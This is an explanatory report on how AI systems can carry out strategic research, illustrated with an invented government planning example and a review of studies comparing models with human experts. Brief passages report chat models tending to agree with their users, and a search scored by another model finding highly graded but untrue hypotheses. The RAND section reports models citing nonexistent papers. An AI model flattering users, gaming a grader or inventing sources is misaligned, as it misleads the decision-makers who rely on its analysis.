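# Automated strategic research: how AI systems might do it, what it costs, and who controls access to them

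## What strategic research is and what it means to automate it

Strategic research is research into which course of action to take when outcomes are uncertain, other actors respond and feedback is slow. Military staffs, think tanks, consultancies, investment firms and foundations employ people to do it. These people usually produce a study that compares several courses of action and recommends one. AI models already do some of the reading, summarising and drafting. Automating strategic research means giving them more of the work, up to and including the choice of what to study.

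### Three marks

Outcomes are uncertain when nobody can predict, even with good data, what each option will lead to. Other actors respond when people or organisations notice a choice and change what they do because of it. *Asking Strategic Questions* (Hill and Gerras, 2020), a US Army War College guide for national security staff, cites the military adage that "the enemy gets a vote" and concludes that the answers to most important strategic questions are provisional. Feedback is slow when the results arrive years after the choice, mixed with the effects of everything that happened in between.

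Many hard problems have only some of these features. An engineer who designs a dam faces uncertain floods and may wait decades to learn whether the spillway was big enough, but has no opponent who adapts to the design. A chess player does have such an opponent, but learns the result the same day. Algorithmic share trading is a closer case. According to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, competition quickly shifted trading decisions to machines once traders had a verified measure on which machines did better. The essay contrasts this with business strategy, where feedback is slower, causes are harder to identify, and the objective is less well defined.

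A government example shows all three marks strongly. In 1951 RAND, a research institute under contract to the US Air Force, began to study how American bombers would fare under atomic attack. In the first phase, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined where to put the bombers, considering each base's distance from its targets and from the places where an enemy could launch an attack on it. The next phase produced RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), which found that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent any sizable counterattack.

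Official war games had suggested the opposite, with American bombers still getting away to retaliate even though the Soviet Union devastated the United States. RAND objected that the designers had assumed a fixed amount of warning, when a real enemy would choose tactics to reduce it, and that too many games sent the attackers into the strongest American defences when they could have flown around them. In effect, the designers had left out the other side's response. Feedback was also limited, because the study concerned forces planned for 1960 and 1961, and the only full test of its conclusions was the war the policy was meant to prevent.

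The business example in *Can AI Do Strategy?* is milder. Apple bought its laptop chips from other companies, and they limited performance. Designing its own chips had already worked for its phones, so Apple concluded that the same approach could work for laptops. It had no past results from laptops with its own chips to consult. Rivals and suppliers could react, and a new chip takes years to design and sell.

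Planning for humanity's long-run future is the extreme case of strategic research. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes research on how AI progress might accelerate very rapidly, or how to govern resources if civilisation expands into space. Many of the AI systems and political dynamics that researchers study do not exist yet, so they often have no way to check their conclusions against reality. 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do this research full time on questions related to AI.

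### Forecasting, technical research and decisions

A strategic researcher needs forecasts of what will happen, but also has to come up with options and compare them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* illustrates the difference with a series of questions. "What will happen if X continues?" calls for a forecast from existing trends. "What happens if I do X?" calls for knowledge of causes, and "What would happen if we did Y instead?" requires reasoning beyond the available data. In the essay's example, analysts at the delivery company DoorDash might see that customers with discount coupons buy more. That pattern is enough to predict who will buy, but it is a poor guide to whether to hand out more coupons, since many of those customers would have bought anyway.

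Technical AI researchers study how to build something, such as a model that makes fewer errors in code, and they can usually test it by running it. A laboratory deciding which of five safety problems to staff first faces a strategic question, even though the subject is technical, because the answer depends on what rival laboratories and regulators do next.

A strategic decision belongs to whoever has the authority to commit to it. RAND's 1956 report recommended some fifty measures, at a cost of about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence, but the Air Force was free to ignore them. The report described itself as a study of "how best to spend whatever budget is chosen" and explicitly took no position on how many B-52 bombers the country needed.

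A war plan only partly fits the definition of strategic research. The comparison of campaigns behind it does fit. One strategic question that Hill and Gerras give is how effective a campaign plan would be if the force lost access to its bases in some country, and the work of answering it has all three marks. But most of the pages in a real plan deal with who moves where, on which day, with how much fuel. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, in an essay on the thinking behind the research organisation Convergence, would call the study of such matters tactics research, which asks how to execute a given strategic plan. They add that the boundary is gradual. And once a commander signs the plan, it is a decision rather than research.

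A research funder's priority list raises a different doubt, about whether anyone responds to it. A disease does not, but other funders may leave a field when a large foundation enters it, and applicants rewrite their proposals to fit the list. These responses are not hostile, but the definition does not require hostility. Rozendal and colleagues classify the work by which GiveWell, a charity evaluator, identifies its priority programmes as strategy research, and its evaluation of individual charities as tactics research or an input to it. They define strategy research more loosely than it is defined here, as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", with no condition about other actors. On the stricter definition, a funder's list qualifies if the people who wrote it had to think about what others would do and will wait years for results. A list that ranks known treatments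 by a settled measure of cost per patient does not qualify, however much money depends on it.

Both cases also take a goal as given. Rozendal and colleagues put questions about values, such as whether a funder should care about animals or people not yet born, in a separate category of research that comes before strategy.

### Models, agents and the length of their tasks

In this report, an AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to produce useful text in response to a user's input. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

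An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as search and code, which lets it carry out tasks with many steps. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Every step uses computing power, and the cost of running a trained model on a task is called the inference cost. The developer pays to train a model before anyone uses it, but the total inference cost grows with every task and step.

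The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length means the time a skilled person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements kept by the testing organisation METR, explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

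For example, METR estimates that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

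The 16-hour figure can't be applied to strategic research, because METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear criteria for success that a computer can score. A strategic study can't be scored this way, and much of the skill in it lies in knowing the history and the people involved, which METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when it judged work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and its measurements can't show where strategic research falls in that range.

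### Four degrees of automation

The claim that AI can do strategic research could mean several things, and a demonstration of one is weak evidence for another. The table distinguishes four degrees of automation by how much of the research the AI does.

| Degree | What the AI does | What people still do | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Replies to single questions | Ask, check and carry out the study | Experts who do not know the source rate replies to new questions as accurate, and the cited documents support them |
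| Drafting parts | Writes pieces such as a set of options or a case against the favoured plan | Design the study and draw its conclusion | Teams with the AI produce better studies than teams without it, or equally good ones in fewer hours, checking included |
| Running a project | Breaks up a given question, gathers evidence, compares options and recommends one | Set the question, correct the course, accept or reject the result | Whole studies of new questions survive expert review, with a log of every human correction |
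| Choosing the questions | Decides what needs study, then studies it | Decide whether to act | Questions on record in advance that experts had overlooked and later judge important |

RAND's bomber study illustrates how much these kinds of automation differ. An AI that answers questions could report how much warning a given base would get of a given raid. One that drafts parts could write up twenty possible Soviet attacks. One that runs the project would have to start from the Air Staff's question and find for itself that the war games rested on a bad assumption about warning. One that chooses the questions would have had to see that what mattered was how many American planes would survive a first strike, not how they compared with Soviet planes.

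The evidence gets harder to collect further down the table. For drafting, more text is no evidence of a better study. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which access to a language model gave people a broader but shallower picture of a strategic problem and did not improve their foresight. For whole projects, the log of corrections matters most, since a study that a senior analyst has had to rescue six times only shows that the AI can draft. An AI that proposes a thousand questions will seem to have shown foresight on a few of them, so a fair test has to count the misses too.

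Choosing questions also includes rejecting bad ones. Hill and Gerras give the example "What makes the aircraft carrier essential to American power?", which assumes that the carrier is essential. A system that only answers questions may well list reasons without challenging that assumption. *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on priorities in AI strategy, suggests that AI may manage strategic research within a fixed set of concepts before it gets good at devising new ones. If so, AI could be able to run research projects long before it can choose which ones to run.

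None of these degrees involves any authority. *Can AI Do Strategy?* has its own four-step scale, from an analyst who summarises information to a chief executive who makes major commitments, but it measures how much discretion an organisation grants to the AI. An AI can have discretion without doing research, as when a pricing program may change thousands of prices a day within set limits. It could also choose its own questions and write excellent studies that the organisation always ignores.

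### AI intellectuals and research capacity

Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for decision analysis, gave an early statement of the wider ambition in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025). He defines an "AI intellectual" as a software system that can conduct high-level strategic analysis, make complex judgements, offer insights comparable to those of human intellectuals, and engage in sophisticated research and decision-making. His sample questions include what strategic mistakes Microsoft is making, which public companies would do best to fire their chief executives, and which thirty health measures most people should adopt.

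The notion is broader than strategic research, since it includes decision-making, and the question about health measures hardly involves other actors. But the professions Gooen has in mind are largely those that do strategic research now, such as management consultants, think tank researchers and political strategists. He thinks existing technology is enough to build such systems, a claim that depends on whether anyone can train and check strategic judgement. He also expects them to arrive gradually, as driver assistance came before self-driving cars. They would help first with research and fact-checking, then with drafts and analysis, and people's trust would grow roughly as the systems proved reliable.

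One can track strategic research capacity, the total amount of strategic research of a given quality that people and AI systems together can do in a given time. *Which questions can't we punt* uses the term without a formal definition, in an argument about which questions to leave until that capacity has grown a hundredfold. The most important part of this definition is "of a given quality". Suppose an institute finishes 40 sound studies a year, then acquires an AI system that produces 400 more, of which 60 are as good as the institute's own. Its capacity has risen from 40 to 100, not 440. Even 100 is too high, because the staff have to find the 60 good studies in time they used to spend on their own 40.

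## How an AI system carries out a strategic research project

An AI system can work through a strategic study in much the same order as a human team. It frames the question, gathers evidence, models the other actors, generates options, forecasts the result of each, simulates how others would respond, weighs the options, writes the study and criticizes the draft. In practice the order is looser, because a fact found late can change the question. A language model does nearly all of this by producing text. The steps differ in their instructions, the tools that the surrounding software provides, and the checks that people make.

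This section follows an invented example, with illustrative numbers, through all the steps. The government of a mid-sized country relies on a frontier model that a foreign company runs on servers abroad. Tax officials, hospitals and the national cyber-defence team use it every day. The government wants to know how to prepare for losing access, a worry that became more concrete after the real cut-off of June 2026.

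### Search, representation and aggregation

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) divides strategic thinking into three processes. Search means coming up with possible solutions and trying them until one is good enough. Representation means building a simplified model of the problem and using it to find the answer. Aggregation means combining several weak or partial answers into a stronger one, either by asking many people the same question and taking a vote, or by giving each person part of the problem and fitting their answers together.

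Framing the question, gathering evidence and modelling the actors all build the representation. Generating options is search, and so is forecasting, which tries out each option on paper. Weighing the options and attacking the draft are mostly aggregation. Simulation is partly search and partly aggregation. Csaszar and colleagues list simulated markets and competitors under aggregation because many virtual participants contribute, but each run also tries out an option.

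Csaszar and colleagues expect AI to help these processes unevenly. It clearly makes search faster, but it is less clear that it makes the results better or more varied, since the ideas of 2024-era models would tend to cluster around whatever their training data covered well. AI could change representations more, because managers use frameworks with four or five factors to keep them manageable for people, and a model could handle forty. Csaszar and colleagues call all of this conjecture, but the war games that RAND criticised for assuming a fixed amount of warning show how much can depend on the representation.

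### Framing, evidence and actors

The question "How should we prepare for losing access to a foreign frontier model?" can be read in several ways, and an AI system can list them in a minute. The company might withdraw, its government might order a cut-off, or the country might be left with an older, weaker version. The loss might last a week or several years. To narrow the question, the system needs little more than a conversation and the relevant cabinet papers, but an official has to supply the goal, the budget and the limits. After a few exchanges, they might settle on asking which measures, costing at most 250 million over three years, would most reduce the chance that losing access for 90 days or more stops a critical public service for over a week.

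The most common failure is that the model accepts the question as given. Here it could easily treat a cut-off as outside the country's control and overlook that the country's own preparations might make one more or less likely.

To gather evidence, the model needs a search tool, a way to read long documents, and somewhere to run code for tables and calculations. It collects supplier contracts, foreign export law, past cases in which one state cut another off from a technology, and test results for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. The most useful product is a list of the country's own dependencies. It might show, for example, that 140 public services use the foreign model, that 22 of them are critical, and that 9 of the critical services have no manual fallback. A web search would not find this information, so officials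 have to get it from the ministries. They also have to open the sources behind the important claims, because models sometimes cite documents that do not exist.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool for modelling the actors, one of three that the research organisation thinks near-term AI could support. It would automate open-source intelligence, which means analysing public information to work out what someone is doing and why. When a user clicks on a news story or statement, the system would compare it with a database of facts and earlier inferences about the people and organisations involved. It would then draw new inferences and return about a page on their likely incentives and what they may be leaving out.

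In the example, the user might click on a speech about "trusted partners" by the trade minister of the supplier's country. Along with other material, it would feed a short sheet on each actor:

- The supplier wants revenue and good relations with its own government. It would obey a lawful order to cut access, though it might lobby against one.
- The supplier's government wants to keep advanced capabilities away from rivals and likes having leverage. A cut-off would cost it trust among its allies.
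- Neighbouring countries have the same weakness. They could share the cost of a reserve system, or compete for the same hardware.

These entries can be plausible and still wrong. Forethought warns that plausible theories are easy to generate, but it is hard, and sometimes impossible from public information, to know which one is correct. It adds that such tools would give people more reason to reveal information selectively. Diplomats who talk to the other government should therefore correct the sheet, and every entry should list the evidence for and against it.

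### Options and forecasts

When Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for three events that could make business schools obsolete, it produced three reasonable ones, then a six-point plan for coping with the first. The researchers judged most of this to be about what an MBA student could produce. They also noticed that the model could produce distinct scenarios for a long time before repeating itself.

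A long list of options takes little effort to produce, but the options may all be obvious. One remedy is to describe the problem through an analogy and ask the model again. Csaszar and colleagues cite the brokerage Merrill Lynch, which imagined a bank as a supermarket, and suggest that a model could do the same with any comparison. Comparing the foreign model to a gas supply might lead the government to consider a reserve and a second pipeline. Comparing it to a vaccine might suggest joint purchasing with the neighbours, and comparing it to an ally's troops might suggest a treaty. An official then removes the illegal or hopeless options and adds any that only an insider would know about. The list should also include carrying on as before, which models and committees both tend to leave out.

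For the forecasts, Forethought proposes "ambient superforecasting", which would make forecasts as easy to get as web search results. (Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records of prediction.) The user types an ordinary question, such as "Will we lose access?" The tool writes several precise versions, such as "Will the government's main foreign frontier model be unavailable to it for 90 days in a row before October 2029?", and picks a few, perhaps with the user's help. For each one, a specialised forecasting system looks up similar past cases, searches for details of the present one and estimates a probability. The tool then explains the results, including any difference between the precise question and what the user probably meant.

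A single probability is not enough to choose between options. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a 20 per cent chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would change it. They recommend asking conditional questions. In the example, the tool estimates the chance of a long loss of access if the government adopts each option, and the chance that a critical service then stops for over a week. Multiplying the two gives the overall risk, which with the present contracts is 12 per cent times 70 per cent, or 8.4 per cent.

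| Option (all figures illustrative) | Cost, millions | Chance of a long loss | Chance a critical service then stops | Overall risk | Overall risk after simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present contracts | 0 | 12% | 70% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Add a second foreign supplier | 40 | 12% | 45% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Sign an access agreement with the supplier's government | 60 | 6% | 70% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
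| Run an open-weight model at home for the 22 critical services | 90 | 12% | 25% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Run an open-weight model at home for all 140 services | 220 | 12% | 20% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

The decimals make the table's estimates look more certain than they are. States have rarely cut friendly countries off from a frontier model, so the 12 per cent could as easily be 4 or 30. Forethought recognises that base rates help least with some of the questions that matter most, and that current models are inconsistently calibrated, so events they rate as 70 per cent likely may not happen 70 per cent of the time. Forecasting does have an advantage over the other steps because its questions eventually resolve, which lets developers train a system on how accurate its forecasts were. For a decision due this year, someone still has to check whether the past cases the tool chose resemble the current one.

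### Simulating the responses

The last column of the table comes from Forethought's remaining tool, "scenario planning on tap". The user describes a situation and a proposed action. The system fills in the details, asks the user to settle the important ones, and identifies the main actors and background forces. It then simulates how events unfold. Language models play the actors, as in a role-playing game, and another model acts as game master, judging what their decisions lead to. After hundreds of runs, the system reports how often each outcome occurred, which moments decided it, and what might have happened under a different plan.

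Suppose the system runs each option 200 times. In the runs with a second foreign supplier, most cut-offs affect both companies because the same government has authority over them, so the chance that a critical service stops rises from 45 to 60 per cent. The access agreement tends to collapse in the kind of crisis it was meant for, which raises the chance of a long loss from 6 to 9 per cent. The plan for all 140 services uses an open-weight model from a rival power. In some runs the supplier's government objects and tightens access, which raises the chance of a loss from 12 to 14 per cent. The smaller domestic system attracts little attention.

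These counts shouldn't be read as real-world frequencies, because two hundred runs of one model share its assumptions. Forethought notes that a biased game master would distort everything that follows. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, but developers can test the method on historical cases and compare its near-term results with expert forecasts. Csaszar and colleagues similarly ask how accurately the simulated people in virtual crowds mimic real ones.

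The simulation is more useful for finding mechanisms. An analyst who learns from it that one order could cut off both suppliers can check the relevant law, and if the law allows such an order, the finding holds even if only one run produced it. People should therefore read some of the transcripts and ideally play a role or two themselves.

### Weighing, writing and attacking the draft

With the revised figures, a model can use a spreadsheet to calculate each option's cost per percentage point of risk removed. The open-weight model for the critical services costs about 17 million per point, the agreement 29 million, the second supplier 33 million and the system for all 140 services 39 million. Covering 140 services instead of 22 costs an extra 130 million and removes only another 0.2 points. If the true chance of a loss is a third of the estimate, every option costs three times as much per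 point. The order stays the same, but the cabinet might reasonably do nothing.

The calculation also contains a value judgement, because it counts only critical public services and ignores the effect on a bank or factory that loses the model. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still reach different conclusions because they differ in goals, constraints and tolerance for risk. Ministers have to make that choice, and they may not notice if it is already built into what the model measures.

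Writing the study is the easiest step for language models, but fluent prose can keep readers from noticing weak support. A good draft gives a recommendation, the level of confidence in the analysis and the conditions that would change the advice. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete, observable triggers for reassessment. Here the triggers could be a bill in the supplier's country to license foreign use of frontier models, or a failed test of the domestic system.

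A second model can then criticise the draft. Csaszar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a plan for a business school with a billion-dollar gift, and it returned 15 objections, including that a curriculum built around current technology could quickly become obsolete. They argue that this is much cheaper than having skilled staff spend days on a critique. They also argue that a model will freely contradict a chief executive, but this is too generous, since chat models often agree with their users. Concealing who wrote the plan and who favours it helps, as does using a model from a different developer, which may not miss the same problems.

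The critic might point out that the domestic system runs on imported chips, which the same foreign government could withhold. Buying spares in advance adds 15 million to the cost. The critic might also object to the second-supplier option, even if it is improved with software that switches between many models. The Tokyo company Sakana AI sells such software, Fugu, partly as a way to depend less on any single provider. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports the objection that Fugu still depends on the models in its pool.

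The best objection would be that the table presents the options as alternatives when they can be combined. If the government combines the access agreement with the domestic model for critical services, the risk falls to 9 per cent times 25 per cent, or about 2.3 per cent. Including the spare chips, this costs 165 million, and it is both cheaper and less risky than the 140-service plan. Most of the critic's other objections will add little, and someone has to find the two or three that change the advice.

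### The RAND report on AGI

Sarma and colleagues document how they used AI models to produce a report reviewing forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They developed the report between October and December 2025, and models wrote most of the prose.

The lead researcher began with structured outlines and conceptual direction. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and later Claude Opus 4.5, wrote draft syntheses from what they had learned in training. The team reviewed the drafts for accuracy, compared the citations with the original sources and added recent publications. Over dozens of exchanges, a reviewer identified a specific problem, such as an unclear argument or missing context, a model proposed a revision, and the reviewer accepted it or asked for another. In the final stages, the team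 still used the models for small improvements, help with fact-checking and late news. Finally, each of the four coauthors independently checked every reference, partly with a model's help. The work also went through RAND's normal quality review.

They found three recurring kinds of error:

- Citations had wrong years, misattributed quotations or the wrong version of a paper, and some papers did not exist.
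- Facts were out of date, distinct concepts ran together, and drafts made claims more confidently than their sources did.
- Drafts repeated points across sections, used terms inconsistently and introduced claims without support.

The team saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but it stayed alert to blind spots that all the models might share. Some of the citation problems probably arose because the models drafted from memory. An agent with a search tool can open the cited paper but can still misread it.

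Of the four degrees of automation, this project fits "drafting parts", although the models drafted most of the text. People framed the question, judged what was relevant and prioritised the recommendations. The report also synthesises public literature, which suits language models better than a problem that depends on a ministry's private files. Sarma and colleagues believe the method let a small team produce a more comprehensive and rigorous synthesis more quickly, but they do not compare their results with those of a team that worked without models. They also name the kinds of error they found without saying how many there were.

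### Letting software direct the search

Sarma and colleagues expect software to take over much of the coordination that their team did by hand. In June 2026, Sakana AI launched Marlin, a commercial product meant to do this for business strategy. The user enters a topic and answers a few questions to narrow it. Marlin then works for up to about eight hours without human input, forming hypotheses, gathering information and verifying its findings. It produces slides and a report of up to a hundred pages, and the customer makes the decision.

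Sakana AI says on its product page, *Sakana Marlin, Your Virtual CSO*, that Marlin uses a method called AB-MCTS to choose which lines of inquiry to pursue or drop over hundreds or thousands of cycles. The company says Marlin is unsuited to niche subjects with little public data and to research that relies entirely on internal data. Marlin could therefore study foreign export law for the mid-sized country, but could not compile the list of dependencies on its own.

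*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, whose full name is adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree in which every node is an answer with a score between 0 and 1. In each cycle, the system picks a place in the tree, has a model write either a new answer or a revision of an existing one, scores the result, and uses the score to update its estimates for the branches above.

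In each cycle, the system either writes a new answer or revises an existing one. For each possible move, it keeps a probability distribution over the score that the move might yield. It draws one number at random from each distribution and makes the move with the highest draw, a rule known as Thompson sampling. Suppose the question is why access might end. A hypothesis about a trade dispute has scored around 0.7, one about the supplier's bankruptcy has scored around 0.3, and the distribution for a new hypothesis is still wide. The draws are 0.68, 0.35 and 0.74, respectively, so the system writes a new hypothesis. If that hypothesis scores only 0.2, the system lowers its estimate for new hypotheses and will probably revise the trade dispute hypothesis in the next cycle.

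The method depends on the score, and Misaki and colleagues designed it for tasks whose answers a program can score numerically, such as code that it can run against tests. No such test exists for a hypothesis about a foreign government's intentions, and Sakana AI does not explain on its product page what Marlin uses instead. If another model grades the hypotheses, a longer search will find hypotheses that get high grades, whether or not they are true.

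Picking the right answer can be hard even when there is a fairly objective score. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a test of three models, now well out of date, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. A candidate program's score depended on how many worked examples it got right. With up to 250 model calls per puzzle, the search found a correct solution to over 30 per cent of the puzzles. When a simple rule had to choose two final answers from the search's output, the success rate fell to 19.2 per cent, which means the rule failed to pick a correct solution for more than a third of the puzzles the search had solved.

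Sakana AI's *The Future of Hormuz* (2026) shows what a finished product can look like, although the label "powered by Sakana Marlin" leaves open how much people wrote or corrected. It concerns Iran's effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz after the American and Israeli attack of February 2026. It models the actors well. Iran can keep the strait closed without physically blocking it, because an occasional hit on a ship keeps war-risk insurance so expensive that tankers stay away. The United States is running short of interceptor missiles and has elections in November. The analysis derives three scenarios from such pressures: a compromise around autumn (55 per cent), an agreement within weeks (35 per cent) and escalation (10 per cent). An update dated 5 August adds that the quick agreement would become the most likely outcome if Washington kept to its new, softer position.

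The analysis gives reasons for ranking the scenarios in this order, but no calculation behind the percentages. The Japanese and English versions also give different surnames for the Iranian adviser who declared the strait closed, a small error of the kind RAND's reviewers were looking for. The scenarios mainly forecast what Washington and Tehran will do. Japan gets about 95 per cent of its imported crude from the Middle East, so a Japanese oil refiner could use these forecasts, but it would still have to work out its own options and what each would cost.

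## How AI strategic work compares with that of human experts

Researchers have tested AI systems against people on several parts of strategic research: predicting which option will do best, running a simulated company, writing advice for executives, producing a full policy paper and collecting evidence for human analysts. None of the tests described here covers a whole strategic study, from an open question through a recommendation to its results.

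The AI systems did best at prediction, where several models beat experienced managers. Human experts did much better than the AI systems at written advice, although the test favoured the experts. Papers from leading economics journals usually beat AI-written ones.

### Predicting which ventures will succeed

A model's foresight is hard to test on past events because its training data may already contain the outcomes. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) avoided this problem by using 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers posted every prediction online before the results came in.

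GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of each project, about 500 words long, which covered the product, team and risks but left out the money raised so far. Each model read two summaries at a time, wrote a short analysis and predicted which project would raise more. It compared every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and the projects were ranked by their number of wins. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, who made three comparisons each, and combined their answers into one crowd ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, so that they could not use AI.

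The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the projects' predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if it is random. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, and most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The best investor scored 0.45, the crowd of managers 0.19 and the worst investor 0.04. These scores correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 6 places for Gemini, 9 for the best investor and 11 for the crowd, compared with about 12 for random ordering.

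The lead over the crowd is statistically solid, but the lead over the best investor is less certain. Csaszar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.063 for it, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. Their introduction also overstates this lead by saying that the best investor ordered roughly 60 per cent of pairs correctly. The detailed results give 67 per cent, against 79 per cent for Gemini.

The format may also have helped the models. The investors had to rank 30 projects at once, whereas the models compared two at a time, which the researchers preferred because ranking a whole list directly is more prone to error. The managers also compared projects in pairs, but most pairs had only one or two judges.

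Investors care more about finding the few big successes than about ranking every project correctly. By the amount of money their top five picks raised, the crowd of ordinary managers did about as well as the stronger frontier models. The managers' picks raised 85 per cent as much as the true top five, the models' picks more than 83 per cent, and the best investor's about 50 per cent. But a single lucky or unlucky pick could greatly change an evaluator's score, because one project raised $481,926, roughly two fifths of the total for the true top five.

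When the researchers averaged the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with that of the best investor, the correlation fell to 0.67. But they combined only finished rankings, and a person who could question the model's reasoning might have added more. The GPT-5 models and Gemini also did well on a second sample of 26 projects, with somewhat lower correlations, but no people took part in that test.

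This is good evidence about one step of strategic research, comparing options that someone else has already described. It provides little evidence about cases where other actors respond. A Kickstarter campaign has no opponent who studies the forecast and changes plans, and its result arrives within weeks. Csaszar and colleagues name settings with strategic interaction and settings with longer horizons as the next things to test.

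They also cite older evidence on general forecasting that supports the same conclusion. In a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the combined forecasts of several language models rivalled those of strong groups of human forecasters. That study is too old to show how current models compare with the best superforecasters. Even if current models matched them, that would show parity only in the forecasting step of strategic work.

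### Running a simulated company

Strategy, unlike forecasting, often means committing money for years before anyone knows whether the plan is working. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested AI on this kind of decision with Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue, and a newer one, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two.

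Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the old battery. Sales of the new one can grow very quickly, but only after several years of research spending with little return. Players who ignore the new battery can make good profits for a while but end up with a shrinking company, while those who spend too much on it too early run out of money. In the simulation, players are also fired if they lose money for three years in a row or miss their sales forecasts badly enough.

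Allen and McDonald ran 21 proprietary and 13 open-source models through the simulation. Software gave the model each year's figures, and the model returned 14 numbers and an explanation of its strategy. The models might have read about how to win, so the software renamed the company, its products and its customers. This seems to have worked. When the researchers asked six models how to win the original simulation, four gave detailed descriptions that matched the teaching materials. When they asked about it under the new name, none gave any useful information.

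The overall score averages total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new battery, each rescaled as (x − min)/(max − min) so that the worst run on each measure gets 0 and the best gets 1. For comparison, Allen and McDonald used the first attempts of 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American university.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. Newer and generally more capable models did worse. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below the student average, and Allen and McDonald report the same decline for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. These models made high profits from the old battery and neglected the new one. In one explanation, GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on the new battery, citing long lead times and a poor fit with market demand at the time.

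GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed among the best in the Kickstarter tournament, but predicting which of two ventures will attract more money evidently does not guarantee investing well over eight years. The two studies' findings also differ on which general abilities matter. In the tournament, models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tended to predict better. In the simulation, the latest models scored higher on a graduate-level science test but managed the company worse.

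The newer models' results may understate their ability, because nobody told the players whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth. A model that assumed the goal was profit did well on profit but lost marks on revenue and growth. The students had a strong hint about the exercise's purpose, because their course covered disruption and the balance between old and new businesses.

Allen and McDonald tested whether the models had misunderstood the goal by explicitly telling them to emphasise the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so a misunderstood goal explains at most part of their weakness. The same instruction made o3-mini do much worse, because it overspent on the new battery and was fired early in the simulation. In an easier mode without firing, the newer models still made high profits and did poorly with the new battery.

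The simulation includes slow feedback and commitments that are hard to undo, which the Kickstarter test lacks. But its competitors appear only as news items and pressure on prices, and they do not react to the player as real rivals would. It is also designed so that modest early investment in the new technology pays off. A company whose promising new technology turned out to be worthless would have been better off with GPT-5's caution. A high score therefore shows that a player can follow a balanced plan through a difficult period, but not that the player can tell which new technologies are worth investing in.

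### Writing advice for executives

Most strategic research ends in a document, and Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on this kind of work in *EuroExec*. The researchers, who work at Sovrano AI, recruited 47 people with European business experience to write 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. The recruits also wrote checklists of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should contain. Six models answered every question from a single prompt, without search or other tools, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it.

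The graders scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning and knowledge of the local market. They also marked each answer against the checklist and ranked all the answers by preference. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 and met at least 60 per cent of the checklist. Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9 per cent of the questions, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 34.1 per cent. The other three models solved between 18 and 27 per cent.

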